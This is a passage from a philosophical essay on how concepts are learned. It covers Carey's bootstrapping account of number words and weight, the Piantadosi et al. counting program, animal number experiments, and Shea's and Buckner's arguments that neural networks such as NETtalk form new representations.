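In Carey's view, the child probably infers only that if she adds one thing to a set and counts again, she will end on the next word in her list. She does not yet have the successor function, which takes any whole number to the next one and which mathematicians use to define all the whole numbers. Carey doubts that a three-year-old has any mental symbol for the relation "successor". The relation is implicit in how she counts, and it extends only as far as her list does.

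Even this modest inference may come later than Carey thought. In 2014 she said that it separates subset-knowers from cardinal-principle knowers. Yet Carey and Barner report that about half of children who have recently become cardinal-principle knowers cannot say which number results from adding one thing to a set. These children can count out seven fish when asked, so they must not need the inference to do that. Training helps cardinal-principle knowers but not subset-knowers who start out equally bad at the task. So children apparently have to master the counting procedure before they can work out what it implies.

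Experiments on sharing support the same conclusion. The psychologists Olivier Frydman and Peter Bryant asked children to share 15 sweets equally among three recipients, let them count one recipient's share, and then asked how many the others had. Most five-year-olds succeeded, but four-year-olds, though old enough to be cardinal-principle knowers, generally failed. The four-year-olds could deal out sweets one by one, and presumably could count, but did not see that dealing equally guarantees that everyone gets the same number.

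Carey and Barner leave open whether becoming a cardinal-principle knower involves an insight or only another blind procedure. There is strong evidence that children pass through these stages, but much weaker evidence that an analogy with small sets takes them from one stage to the next. In *Language, procedures, and the nonperceptual origin of number word meanings*, Barner rejects the analogy account and holds that children learn small and large number words through unrelated mechanisms.

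### What is new at the end

Carey holds that SEVEN is a new primitive concept, whose meaning comes partly from its place in the count list and from how the child uses the list. If she is right about the steps, "one" to "four" also gain new meanings, because each is now a step in the count as well as a label for a stored model.

Carey thinks that numerical content has a source in parallel individuation, which already respects facts about number. The infant's mind adds a symbol to its model when someone adds a cracker to a set, and removes one when someone takes a cracker away. But parallel individuation has no symbol for "one more" or for the number of crackers. Carey calls this information implicit because it exists only in how the mind handles its symbols. Once the child has learned to count, she has symbols that express the information, and she can use them for sets too large for parallel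 individuation.

The new concepts are only part of an adult's understanding of number. Children later connect number words with analog magnitudes, form a general concept of number and realise there is no highest number. Fractions take much longer. According to Carey, half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT, a university entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals.

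Whether SEVEN adds to a child's expressive power depends partly on what logic she already has. A logician can define "exactly two crackers" without a number word: there is a cracker x and a cracker y, x is not the same as y, and every cracker is either x or y. Defining "exactly seven" this way takes seven letters and 21 clauses to state that no two of them stand for the same cracker, but no new operations. If a toddler can freely combine SOME, EVERY, NOT, AND, OR and SAME, she can already express "exactly seven" in Fodor's sense, however long the definition is.

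Carey therefore has to show more than that each of the three systems fails separately. In 2014 she described the logical abilities of infants and toddlers as virtually unstudied, although her own laboratory had been working on them for four years. She also said that discovering another innate representation of number would falsify her account. In 2019, Carey and Barner still allowed that children might have innate logical knowledge of the whole numbers, but they had seen no evidence for it and no theory of how a child would work out that number words were about this knowledge.

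Even if children have the necessary logic, they might not use it to learn number words. Carey is confident that they do not construct arithmetic the way logicians do, because logicians managed it only after two thousand years of work on formal logic. This history is a good reason to doubt that three-year-olds define SEVEN with variables and clauses, but it isn't evidence about what they could express in principle. The evidence so far gives more support to Carey's claim about how children learn than to her claim that their expressive power grows.

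### Weight and density: concepts that do not translate

When children learn number concepts, they keep the systems they started with and add a new one. Carey thinks that children sometimes also have to replace old concepts with new ones, and that neither set can be translated into the other. She calls such sets "locally incommensurable", because the child and the adult still share most of their other concepts.

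Young children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, although they accept that a large piece weighs something. Carey argues that they have a single concept, roughly "degree of heaviness", which covers both how heavy a thing is and how heavy it is for its size, so they do not seem to be simply mistaken about weight. Adults cannot translate this concept as WEIGHT, because every piece of matter has weight, however small, or as DENSITY, because a small piece of Styrofoam is as dense as a large one. Children cannot state the adult distinction because they have only the one concept. Carey compares this to the concept of "degree of heat" that a group of experimenters in Florence once used, which did not distinguish heat from temperature.

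Several concepts have to change together. A child with this concept of heaviness also has a different concept of matter from an adult's. She counts something as physically real if people can perceive it and it affects other things, so she may say that dreams are made of air, or that shadows are still there in the dark. To an adult, matter is whatever has weight and takes up space. The child cannot adopt this definition while she thinks small pieces of matter weigh nothing, but she has little reason to think they must weigh something until her concept of matter changes.

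A child's concept of number also matters to how she understands weight. Carey reports that children who understand that numbers can be divided without end also understand that every part of an object has weight, while children who think only whole numbers are numbers do not yet understand this.

The psychologist Carol Smith developed lessons to help students make the change. Students start with the formula that density equals weight divided by volume, which they can understand only as "something equals something divided by something". The formula is a placeholder structure, like the memorised count list. Students then work with drawings of boxes that contain dots. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. If two objects have four boxes each, but one has two dots per box and the other has five, they have 8 and 20 dots.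 This shows students how objects of the same size can differ in weight.

Other lessons challenge the old concept. Students who say that one grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain how fifty grains can weigh something. They also use a very sensitive balance to weigh a fingerprint. Later they use the boxes and dots to work out a rule for which objects will float in which liquids, which they could not state while they had only one concept for weight and density. Carey says that a large proportion of secondary school students never complete the change, even with science lessons.

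Density is an awkward example for Carey in one respect, because it has a definition. A defender of Fodor could say that the student just combines WEIGHT, VOLUME and DIVISION. Carey agrees that DENSITY is a complex concept. But the student cannot use the definition at first, because her old concept of weight mixes weight with density. She has to acquire the new concept of weight at the same time as DENSITY. WEIGHT is therefore more important to Carey's argument than DENSITY.

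The psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos doubt that any two sets of concepts can be incommensurable in this way. They argue that if bootstrapping leads from the old concepts to the new ones, some function must take one set to the other, and this function would be a translation. Carey replies that translation means expressing a statement in a language one already has, as when an English speaker translates "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy". Smith's students cannot do this with statements about density. They use their old concepts to build a new language, and can make the statements only once they have it.

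## Whether Carey's bootstrapping is more than combination

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a program that learns to count just by combining operations it already has. Children might learn the same way, in which case learning "seven" need not add anything to what a child can express. Piantadosi and colleagues presented the program as a way to make Carey's account precise, but Carey denies that it models bootstrapping at all.

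### A program that learns to count

The program looks for a rule that takes a set of things and returns a number word. It builds rules out of fifteen operations, which the researchers think children have by the time they start to learn number words:

| Kind | Operations |
|---|---|
| Small sets | Test for exactly one member, exactly two, or exactly three |
| Changing sets | Pick one member, take members away, join two sets, find what two sets share |
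| Logic | AND, OR, NOT, IF |
| The count list | Next word, previous word, test whether two words are the same |
| Recursion | Apply the whole rule again to another set |

None of these operations takes a number and returns the next number. "Next word" only moves along the memorised list, as a child can move from "c" to "d" in the alphabet.

A "one"-knower's rule answers "one" if the set has one member, and otherwise gives no answer. The rules for "two"-knowers and "three"-knowers add a test for each further size. The rule for counting has two parts:

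1. If the set has one member, answer "one".
2. Otherwise, take one member away, apply the whole rule to what is left, and answer with the word that comes after the result.

Suppose the set is three biscuits, A, B and C. It has more than one member, so the program takes A away and applies the rule to B and C. That set also has more than one member, so the program takes B away and applies the rule to C alone, which gives "one". The answer for B and C is therefore the next word, "two", and the answer for all three is the word after that, "three". The same rule works for any number of biscuits up to the number of words in the list.

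The researchers trained the program on sets paired with number words. They took the frequency of each word from transcripts of English speech to children aged 20 to 40 months, in which "one" is by far the most common. In the main simulation they picked a quarter of the words at random, to allow for children who misunderstand what an adult is talking about. The program scores each rule with Bayes' theorem:

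P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(rule) is the rule's probability before any data. Shorter rules start with a higher probability, and rules that use recursion get a large extra penalty. P(data | rule) measures how well the rule predicts the words. With ten words in the list, a word gets a probability of 0.775 if the rule returns it, 0.025 if the rule returns a different word, and 0.1 if the rule gives no answer. Giving no answer is therefore better than giving a wrong one, so the program, like a child, leaves the larger number words without a definite meaning for a while instead of calling every large set "three".

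The main simulation penalized recursion by a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Each correctly labelled set of four or more things multiplies the odds of the counting rule over the "three"-knower's rule by 7.75. If the two rules were otherwise equally simple, thirteen such sets would outweigh the penalty, though each wrongly labelled one would divide those odds by four. Large numbers are rare in speech to children, so the evidence builds up slowly. The program passes through the "one"-knower, "two"-knower and "three"-knower stages, then switches to a rule that covers the whole list. After 200 examples, the counting rule was about 60,000 times as probable as a simple "three"-knower's rule.

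The program explains why the jump happens better than it explains when. With no extra penalty for recursion, it starts counting soon after it learns "one". With a penalty of e¹⁰⁰, it remains a "four"-knower for a long time. Penalties between about e²⁰ and e⁶⁵ give roughly the sequence seen in children. That range is wide, but the researchers had no independent way to choose a value.

Fodor could accept all of this, because the program could express the counting rule before it had any data, and the rule's parts determine its meaning. Piantadosi and colleagues themselves hold that novelty in development comes from old pieces working together in new ways.

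### Carey's three objections

Carey gives three reasons why this is not Quinian bootstrapping. First, she thinks children have no mental symbols for "set of one" or "set of two" to put into a definition. Their minds handle sets of one and two differently, but their first explicit symbols for these sizes are the words "one" and "two". Even after a child can count, the meaning of "seven" lies largely in the counting procedure, not in a definition.

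The point about procedures is weaker than it looks, because the program's rule is itself a procedure. The rule contains no symbol for seven, only instructions that lead to the word "seven" when there are seven things. But the program also needs a test for whether there is just one thing, which it can combine freely with IF and "next word". Carey objects that the program's designers assume, without evidence, that children can use such general logical resources to form hypotheses about number words. She seems right about this, but the same gap in the evidence makes it hard for her to show that children lack those resources.

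She also objects that the program learns each meaning independently, so that knowing "one" plays no part in learning to count. This is a little too strong. The counting rule is the "one"-knower's rule with a new ending in place of "otherwise, give no answer". Because the program searches by changing one piece of a rule at a time, it could easily get from the "one"-knower's rule to the counting rule. But the tests for two and three don't appear in the counting rule, so a learner could skip those stages. For Carey, the meanings of the small number words are one side of the analogy, so the child needs them.

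Piantadosi and colleagues accept this difference and suggest how to test it. If their program is right, a child who heard number words only for sets of up to three would never learn to count, because a simpler rule would explain everything she had heard. If children learn to count through an analogy, she might learn anyway, and hearing more about large sets might not help. They cite a finding that children who hear more talk about numbers know more number meanings, even after controlling for their families' socioeconomic status. This does little to settle the question, because more talk would also help a child learn the count list and the small numbers that Carey's analogy needs.

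Carey's remaining objection is that nothing explains why the learner works with just these fifteen operations. Children know other things about quantity, and a great deal that has nothing to do with number. If the program had to include all of it, the number of possible rules would grow enormously, and Carey already thinks it unrealistic for a child to consider over 11,000 of them. That figure is weak support for her objection, because the program's space of possible rules is infinite and the researchers kept about 11,000 of the better ones only to calculate probabilities. They also don't claim that children search as the program does. They wanted to work out what an ideal learner would conclude from the evidence.

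The question of relevance remains. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that similar operations appear in models of how people learn about kinship, causes and magnetism. This is a good reason to include the operations, but it doesn't justify leaving everything else out.

### A parrot and four monkeys

Carey thinks two experiments on animals show that learners don't need the program's kind of search. She ran one of them with the psychologist Irene Pepperberg on Alex, an African grey parrot whom Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex knew more than 200 words. Pepperberg had taught him to use "three" and "four" for sets of those sizes, then "two" and "five", and then "one" and "six", so he never learned the words as a list.

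She then taught him to name plastic numerals from 1 to 6, without showing him a numeral together with a set of that size. When she showed him two numerals in different colours and asked which colour number was bigger, he answered correctly without training. Before that, he had heard "bigger" used only for physical size. He must have linked the numerals to amounts through the words he used for both.

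The main test used 7 and 8. Alex spent about a year learning to name these numerals (he pronounced "seven" as "sih-none"), with nothing to indicate that they stood for numbers. In a few hours of further training, he learned that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Nobody told him how many things 7 or 8 stood for. The first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "sih-none". With eight objects, he said "sih-none" and immediately corrected himself to "eight". Later he had to pick the set of seven or eight from three sets of coloured blocks. He was right in 11 of 12 trials, and guessing would give about four.

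Alex could not have used the program's counting rule, because he had no list on which to find the next word. Nor did anyone pair "seven" with sets of seven, which is the only kind of evidence the program uses. Carey notes that Alex's conclusion was "wildly unwarranted", since what he had learned was also consistent with 7 standing for twenty. But it was a sensible guess, because the numbers he had words for had always gone up in steps of one.

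The experiment is better evidence about how Alex chose than about whether he gained a new concept. To answer correctly, he had to tell seven blocks from six and eight. If he could already do that, he may only have attached a new word to an amount he could already represent. A defender of Fodor could add that "the next size up from six" is a combination. Carey does not know which of Alex's mental systems represented the sizes, so she can't rule this out. Alex was also the only bird tested, and his training was highly unusual.

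The other experiment, by Livingstone and colleagues in 2009, used four young male rhesus macaques. On some days they chose between two arrays of 1 to 21 dots, and on others between two symbols from an arbitrary list of 21, the digits 1 to 9 and twelve letters. They touched their choice on a screen and received one pulse of juice or water for each dot, or as many pulses as the symbol's position in the list. They became very accurate at both tasks. When they first had to choose between an array and a symbol, such as four dots and the symbol 7, they picked whichever earned more, without further training.

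The monkeys made more errors with larger sets of dots, even when the difference between the sets stayed the same, but they did not make more errors with symbols for larger amounts. Carey concludes that they stored the symbols as an ordered list and aligned it with amounts, much as children align the count list with approximate magnitudes after they learn to count. Livingstone and colleagues thought that the monkeys had instead learned how much juice each symbol was worth. Carey answers that if the monkeys had chosen by the amount of juice in both tasks, their errors should have grown in both. She acknowledges that no monkey worked out the value of a new symbol. The experiment makes it more plausible that children can align a list with amounts, but it provides little evidence about whether the result is a new primitive concept.

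### Whether the analogy assumes what it should explain

Carey's account may be circular even if children do use an analogy. Lance Rips and his colleagues argued that a child can't conclude that each number word stands for one more than the word before unless she can already represent "one more than n" for any number n. But if she can, she already has something equivalent to the whole numbers. Rey raised a similar objection.

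Carey replies that the child needs much less than this. The child only has to notice that taking two things from three leaves one and taking one from two leaves one, which infants' early systems already support. Carey agrees that an analogy needs two structures to align, but says the child has spent more than a year building them. The count list and the stored models of small sets both come before the analogy, and neither contains the whole numbers.

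*Bootstrapping of integer concepts* (Pantsar, 2021) sets out a fuller version of this reply from the philosopher Jacob Beck. Beck's 2017 defence of Carey relies on computational constraints, rules that a mind follows without representing them. For example, someone who infers Q from "P" and "if P then Q" follows a rule of logic that isn't one of her premises. The implicit information about number that Carey finds in parallel individuation is a constraint of this kind. Counting games add constraints from outside, such as the custom of answering "how many?" with the last word counted. Together these constraints give "one" to "four" their meanings, and the child can then extend the pattern to the rest of the count list.

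Beck's reply shows how the first few words could get their meanings without any number concepts to define them. It is less clear how the child gets from there to "five". She cannot think about a rule that her mind merely follows, yet the analogy requires her to respond to the fact that each set has one more member than the last. Carey answers that shared words and ordinary association connect the two structures, much as they connected Alex's numerals with amounts. That could be true, but nobody has yet observed this mechanism in children.

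An account called hybrid bootstrapping fills in this step with an idea from the history of science. Nancy Nersessian, who studies scientific reasoning, traced how James Clerk Maxwell arrived at the concept of an electromagnetic field. He first pictured magnetism as spinning vortices in a fluid, but this didn't explain how neighbouring vortices could interact. He added particles that worked like idle wheels between gears, and later made the vortices elastic to account for static electricity. Each model mixed features of fluids or machines with features of electromagnetism, but his final concept was not mechanical. On this account, children do something similar on a smaller scale. They build a mixed model from the count list and what they know about small sets, try it out, compare it with how people use the words, and revise it.

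Maxwell's case illustrates well how someone can reach a concept that none of his starting points contained. But a defender of Fodor will ask whether "mixing" is just combining. An answer would have to specify how two representations merge and why nobody could define the result in terms of them. The account still describes merging only informally. The 2012 program is better in this respect, because anyone can run it and see which operations it needs.

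### Why children don't learn a different number system

Every emerald examined so far is green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why this leads people to expect that the next one will be green too. He invented a rival property, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All emeralds examined so far are grue as well as green, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman called this problem the new riddle of induction.

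Rips and his colleagues pointed out that number words pose the same riddle. The meanings of "one" to "four" also fit a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. Children occasionally believe something similar. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview with a child who was sure numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again. When the interviewer mentioned a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but said there wasn't.

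The 2012 program does well on this problem. It can express systems that repeat, but it gives them a low probability because their rules are longer and predict the wrong words for large sets. It can also learn systems other than the ordinary numbers. When the researchers labelled the sets with a system that starts again after "five", the program learned that system, although they had to steer the search towards certain kinds of recursive rule. Given data in which one word covered single things and another covered all larger sets, it learned the difference between singular and plural.

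However, which rule is shortest depends on the operations the learner starts with. For someone who starts with GRUE and its counterpart for blue, GREEN needs the longer definition. Piantadosi and colleagues left out any operation that makes numbers repeat because they saw no reason to think young children find this easy, and they admit including one would change their results substantially. This replaces Goodman's riddle with a question psychologists can at least investigate, namely which operations children find easy. The program also takes the count list for granted, so it does not rule out a list that loops, with "one" coming after "fifty".

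Carey and Beck think the riddle is a problem for every theory of learning from examples and so gives no special reason to reject bootstrapping. Pantsar thinks they dismiss it too quickly, because children already have a different way of representing quantity, analog magnitudes. These become less exact as numbers grow, so number words based on them might include one word for 4, another for 5 or 6, and another for anything from 7 to 9. A theory of number learning should explain why children don't interpret the count list this way.

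Pantsar argues that both early systems contribute, and that culture determines which numbers a child learns. Parallel individuation provides the idea of separate things, and the approximate system the idea that quantities continue beyond four, which also makes a looping number system less likely. Through tally marks, count lists and counting games, children then learn numbers that go up by one each time. The Pirahã presumably have the same early systems but no such teaching.

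The evidence on the approximate system is mixed. Pantsar cites a 2018 study by van Marle and colleagues in which measures of both systems predicted children's early knowledge of number words, but only measures of the approximate system still predicted it when children were mastering the cardinal principle. But children seem unable to match larger number words to approximate amounts until about six months after they master that principle. Both findings could be true if the approximate system helps children see that large sets have sizes but doesn't give the words their meanings.

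Culture also makes the child's inference less risky than it first appears. Adults say "seven" when there are seven things and correct her when she miscounts, so she doesn't have to work everything out from four examples. But corrections only help a child who can already represent the right answer, and Fodor asked how she becomes able to represent it.

### New beliefs, new meanings and the role of language

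Rips and Hespos doubt that a child's old and new concepts can really be untranslatable into each other. In *Rebooting the bootstrap argument* (2011), they also ask whether bootstrapping can distinguish a change of meaning from a change of belief. A student who comes to accept that a grain of rice weighs something may have a new concept of weight, or she may have the same concept and a new opinion. Together, the two problems create a dilemma for Carey. If a child can follow the steps from the old concepts to the new ones, perhaps she has only changed her beliefs. If she can't, it is hard to see how she acquired the new concepts.

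In *The Origin of Concepts*, Carey says that a change of belief involves hypotheses stated in existing concepts, while conceptual change creates new primitives. This distinction helps only if we can tell independently that a primitive is new. We can do this for "seven", because a "three"-knower does not use the word for any particular set size and so has no earlier belief about sets of exactly seven to correct. It is harder for WEIGHT, because the evidence for the old concept is mostly what children say and do about weight.

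Spelke also thinks that children get number concepts by combination, but unlike Fodor, she proposes that they discover the whole numbers by mastering a natural language. Grammar lets them combine representations from separate early systems, so that a phrase such as "two crackers" can bring together individual crackers and the size of the set. If these ways of combining concepts come with language, then learning a language adds to what a child can express, even if the child already had all the representations being combined. Fodor would reply that people can't learn a language richer than the one they already think in.

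Grammar does not seem to be enough. The Pirahã and the Mundurukú, another people of the Amazon, speak full languages but have few or no words for exact numbers. Knowing the number words is not always enough either. Pantsar mentions bilingual Mundurukú who knew the Portuguese count words but still estimated when counting would have given an exact answer. Alex went from six to eight without human grammar. That is a small step compared with what children do, but it suggests that a learner can extend a number system without the resources that Spelke considers essential.

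### What children know when they can count

The leap that all these accounts are meant to explain may not happen when children start to count. About half of children who have recently learned to count still can't say which number results from adding one thing to a set, so they can't have learned to count through the inference in Carey's account.

The 2012 program fits this finding better than Carey's analogy does. A learner with its counting rule can find the right word for any set within the range of her count list without representing that adding one object means moving to the next word. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that children could discover this later by reasoning about the rule. But they also assume that all the number words get their meanings when children start counting. If children at first count only as a routine that ends in the answer adults want, the program, like Carey's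 analogy, puts the leap too early.

Children learn that every number has a successor later still, typically at about five and a half. The child who stopped at a million and ninety-nine could presumably count well. The program doesn't cover this step, since it learns what the words in its list mean but not that the list never ends. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that children could infer this in a similar way, because after fifty new words in a row, it would be surprising if the fifty-first were an old one.

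Carey can accept a later leap, since she describes bootstrapping as a long process with several episodes. But if the learning happens in a series of small steps, it is harder to say that one distinctive kind of learning produces the new concepts. Margolis and Laurence, who agree with her that people can learn new primitives, deny that bootstrapping is a single process. Some of its steps are plain memorisation, and Carey allows that building the placeholder structure involves some logical combination. Her best case against Fodor is the step where a child uses shared words to connect the count list with small sets, without representing what the two have in common.

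## Shea: networks can form new representations that are not defined from old ones

Connectionism is the attempt to model the mind with neural networks. Its supporters claim that a network usually represents something with a pattern of activity across many units, not a single unit. Fodor thought this claim was either irrelevant to psychology or an old idea in new terms. Shea thinks this objection and Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a primitive concept rest on the same hidden assumption.

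### Fodor's dilemma for connectionism

In several papers, including a 2004 draft called *Distributed representations; enough already*, Fodor asked what distributed representations are distributed over. As Shea reconstructs the argument, Fodor saw only two possible answers.

On one reading, the units in a network stand for neurons. But all sides already accept that brains use many neurons to represent one thing, rather than a separate neuron for each idea. On this reading, connectionism describes the hardware that a mind runs on, and psychologists can learn nothing from it about how people think.

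The other possibility is that each unit represents some small property, or "microfeature", and the whole pattern represents a weighted combination of these. A pattern for DOG might combine units for fur, four legs and barking. This is the old programme of building concepts out of simpler ones, which Fodor thought had failed.

Many connectionists reply to Fodor by denying that the units in their models correspond to single neurons. Others say that networks combine microfeatures in a way that avoids his objections, or point to networks that add new units as they learn. Shea grants, for the sake of argument, that the old programme has failed. He answers that Fodor overlooked the possibility of a representation distributed over units that carry information without representing anything.

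### Units that carry information but represent nothing

Shea uses a colour-classifying network, built by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell in 2000, to illustrate the difference between carrying correlational information and representing something. They measured the light from each colour sample at 12 wavelengths, turned each reading into a whole number from 0 to 255, and wrote it as eight binary digits. For example, a reading of 211 becomes 11010011. Each digit went to its own input unit, so the network had 96 input units. Shea finds it very hard to see what any one of these units could represent, because its 0 or 1 makes sense only as part of a numeral.

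The example works better for some digits than for others. The last digit shows only whether the reading is odd, which isn't useful to know. The first digit is 1 exactly when the reading is at least 128, so that unit could represent strong reflection at one wavelength.

The case is clearer in a hidden layer, which is any layer between the input and the output. Suppose a hidden layer has only two units. Two vowels produce the activations (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), and two consonants produce (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5). Each unit carries some information about whether the input is a vowel, but if either unit is at 0.5, the input could be a vowel or a consonant. Only the two activations together separate the vowels from the consonants, because they add up to 1.4 for both vowels and 0.6 for both consonants.

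In Shea's view, patterns like these, rather than single units, represent things in a trained network. The single units explain how the patterns developed. Fodor assumed that representations can develop only from other representations.

### NETtalk before and after training

In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to turn written English into phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. Its weights were random at first, and its hidden layer did not separate vowels from consonants. After training, vowels produced one group of activity patterns in that layer and consonants produced another.

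Whether these patterns represent vowels and consonants depends on what gives a representation its content, and Shea tries two theories of this. One is Fodor's own, asymmetric dependence, which holds that a symbol means zebra if zebras cause it and anything else that causes it does so only because zebras do. A horse seen in bad light may cause the symbol because it looks like a zebra, but zebras would still cause it even if horses never did.

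After training, one group of patterns in the hidden layer correlated with vowels and also with the shapes of the letters that spell them. Shea argues that the correlation with shapes depended on the correlation with vowels, because the network came to respond to those shapes only as a step towards producing the right phonemes. The untrained hidden layer also correlated with many properties of the text, but Shea sees no reason to think that any of these correlations depended on another in this way.

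This argument concerns how the network got its weights. Once the weights are fixed, the dependence seems to be reversed. If English spelling changed overnight, NETtalk would still respond to the same letters, whatever sounds they now stood for. In a later example about infants, Shea says it is hard to reach firm conclusions about how Fodor's theory applies to particular cases.

Shea's own theory, infotel semantics, explicitly takes history into account. A state correlates with many things, and its content is whichever of them explains why training or evolution shaped the system to behave as it does. NETtalk's output units represent phonemes because the modellers measured errors against phonemes. Its hidden patterns represent vowels and consonants because later processing uses that difference to get the phonemes right. The hidden layer already carried information before training, but it did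 not yet have content.

NETtalk's input layer represented strings of letters from the start, and an exact formula leads from those strings to the hidden patterns. The formula gives the conditions under which a pattern occurs, not what the pattern represents, so it does not define a vowel as a certain kind of letter string. If it did, every input that produced the vowel pattern would satisfy the definition, and the network could never mistake a consonant for a vowel. Such mistakes are possible if the pattern represents vowels.

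If Shea is right about what the vowel pattern represents, the pattern is what Fodor said learning could not produce. The untrained hidden layer could not represent that content, and the contents of the letters do not determine it.

### Explanation by content

Fodor's hidden assumption, which Shea calls "explanation by content", is that any new representation a psychological process produces must follow rationally from what earlier ones mean. For example, a participant sees small daxes and red daxes, and concludes that daxes are small or red.

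Fodor had a good reason to assume this. Cognitive science succeeds largely by explaining what people do by the content of their mental states, as when someone takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain. If all psychological explanation works this way, a new representation that does not follow from old ones must come from outside psychology, like a concept that results from a bump on the head. The dilemma about connectionism comes from the same view of explanation, because if only content can explain how a representation develops, whatever it develops from either has content or is mere hardware.

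Shea agrees with Fodor that many representations do not develop through rational steps, and he criticises connectionists who try to explain them that way. He thinks Fodor was wrong to conclude that such representations are innate.

Shea's example from human development is a theory of face recognition by the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson. Half an hour after birth, infants prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. This bias, which seems to be innate, supplies a second system with views of faces, and that system gradually learns the statistical properties that distinguish one person's face from another's. An infant who often sees a particular person comes to recognise them. Evolution could not have given her information about that person's face, and the early bias plays no part in recognising them later. Shea doesn't insist that the theory is true, only that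 it shows in detail how people could learn a new representation without inferring it from old ones.

Shea finds a similar step in Carey's account of counting, where the child connects adding an object to a set with moving to the next number word. If he is right, this answers the charge that Carey's account is circular, because nothing the child already represents has to justify the connection. But saying that the step is not rational does not explain how it happens, and researchers don't know the child's learning procedure, whereas they know NETtalk's in full.

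### Sustaining mechanisms

Other critics had already given up the idea that concepts are learned by hypothesis testing, without going as far as Shea. Margolis and Laurence explain ZEBRA as they explain DOG, by a sustaining mechanism that combines the animal's stripes and other visible properties with the assumption that it has a hidden nature. Because of this assumption, the learner stops applying the symbol to the animal if she finds out that it is a painted horse. Two people with very different beliefs about zebras can both have the concept.

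Fodor objected in 2008 that someone can learn a sustaining mechanism and still only acquire the concept, not learn it. He said that the ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they took them to be holes in the fabric of the heavens, and that someone might even acquire a theory of the planets by being dropped on her head. Margolis and Laurence reply that these odd cases can't show that nobody ever learns a concept in the ordinary way, just as penguins don't show that birds can't fly.

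In *The origins of concepts*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf describes a more deliberate process. A child sees her father shaving and thinks of razors as "the kind of thing Daddy uses on his face every morning". She coins a new symbol for that kind of thing, whatever it is. The description helps her pick out razors but is not what the symbol means. If her father grew a beard, the description would no longer fit razors, but the symbol would still stand for them. The same distinction answers the objection that KANGAROO just means "same kind of animal as that one".

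In both accounts, the learner can already represent something useful, such as stripes or her father. The contents of these representations do not define the new concept, but they help explain why she forms it. Shea's claim is more radical because it allows a sustaining mechanism to develop from parts that represent nothing.

### Buckner on abstraction

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses a puzzle from John Locke to examine how a system such as a vision network can get from particular images to a general category. Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none" of the particular kinds of triangle at once. George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner thinks Locke was close to a good idea, and that deep vision networks make it precise.

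The difficulty is what engineers call nuisance variation, meaning differences in size, position, angle and so on that don't affect what kind of thing an object is. The pixels of a cat seen from the front may be more like those of a dog seen from the front than those of the same cat seen from behind. According to Buckner, these networks overcome this by alternating two operations. Convolution checks each position in the image for a feature, such as a vertical edge. Max-pooling then takes the highest activation from a group of neighbouring detectors. If three edge detectors have activations of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 0.8, and it is still 0.8 if the edge moves from the second position to the third.

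After many layers of this, images of chairs end up close together in the network's activations, however different their pixels were. Buckner calls the process transformational abstraction. One representation is more abstract than another, relative to some set of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. Nobody gives the network a definition of a chair, but people do supply the labels, so the network doesn't have to discover for itself that chairs belong together.

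Buckner's account doesn't fit Shea's neatly, because some of the features it describes could be defined from simpler ones. Max-pooling works much like OR, so a pooling unit could mean "an edge here, or here, or here". Buckner also describes networks as building angles from lines and figures from angles. CHAIR is harder to treat as a combination, because an object can have every edge and angle of a chair and still be a cardboard model. But a network that learns only from photographs may represent how chairs look without representing what makes something a chair.

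Buckner limits his claim to an individual's ways of sorting things and does not extend it to concepts with shared standards of correctness. He also doubts that convolution and pooling alone could discover mathematical properties such as the number of things in a set, which is the same whatever order they are counted in. His account therefore does little to explain how someone learns the concept SEVEN.

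### Whether gradient descent is learning

Fodor could reply that NETtalk acquired its vowel patterns without learning them. Weiskopf proposes that a change counts as learning if it comes about through a psychological process, responds appropriately to the environment, lasts fairly long, and either improves an ability or creates a new one. Someone who came to know Latin by taking a pill that rewired her brain would not meet these conditions, because she would skip the gradual process of adjusting to evidence.

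An engineer can copy NETtalk's trained weights into a second network, which, much like someone who takes the pill, will then do everything the first one does without having learned any of it. Training is different because each adjustment to the weights depends on the error on particular examples, and other examples would have led to other weights. So gradient descent is not arbitrary in the way that Fodor's triggering can be.

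It is harder to say whether gradient descent is a psychological process. Weiskopf excludes the immune system's adaptation to its surroundings because the immune system isn't part of the cognitive system. Gradient descent might be excluded for the same reason, since engineers run it on a network and the trained network works without it. Shea counts it as psychological because it is a form of statistical learning, in which the system extracts information from its environment. That is a reasonable use of "psychological", but Fodor could have rejected it.

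Margolis and Laurence add that, in typical cases, what someone learns is related in content to what she experienced, and that the learning process depends on those contents. NETtalk meets the first condition, since it trained on spellings and sounds and came to represent vowels. But gradient descent works only with numbers and would make the same adjustments whatever they stood for, so by this standard NETtalk's training is at best an unusual kind of learning. Margolis and Laurence can allow for exceptions because they are describing typical cases, not defining learning.

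Weiskopf discusses a further objection suggested by Pylyshyn's work. If a mind's primitive symbols are part of its basic architecture, and a person's beliefs and desires cannot directly alter that architecture, then no psychological process can add a primitive. Weiskopf answers that people could add symbols without changing the rules for combining them, much as a language gains nouns without changing its grammar. This answer is hard to apply to networks, because training changes the same weights that determine how the network processes everything else.

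Gradient descent is not learning in Fodor's strict sense, since it neither tests hypotheses nor draws conclusions from evidence. But it isn't brute triggering either, because what the network ends up representing depends systematically on its training examples. It is therefore a counterexample to the division Fodor needed, in which every way of acquiring a representation is one or the other.

### Whether the results are concepts

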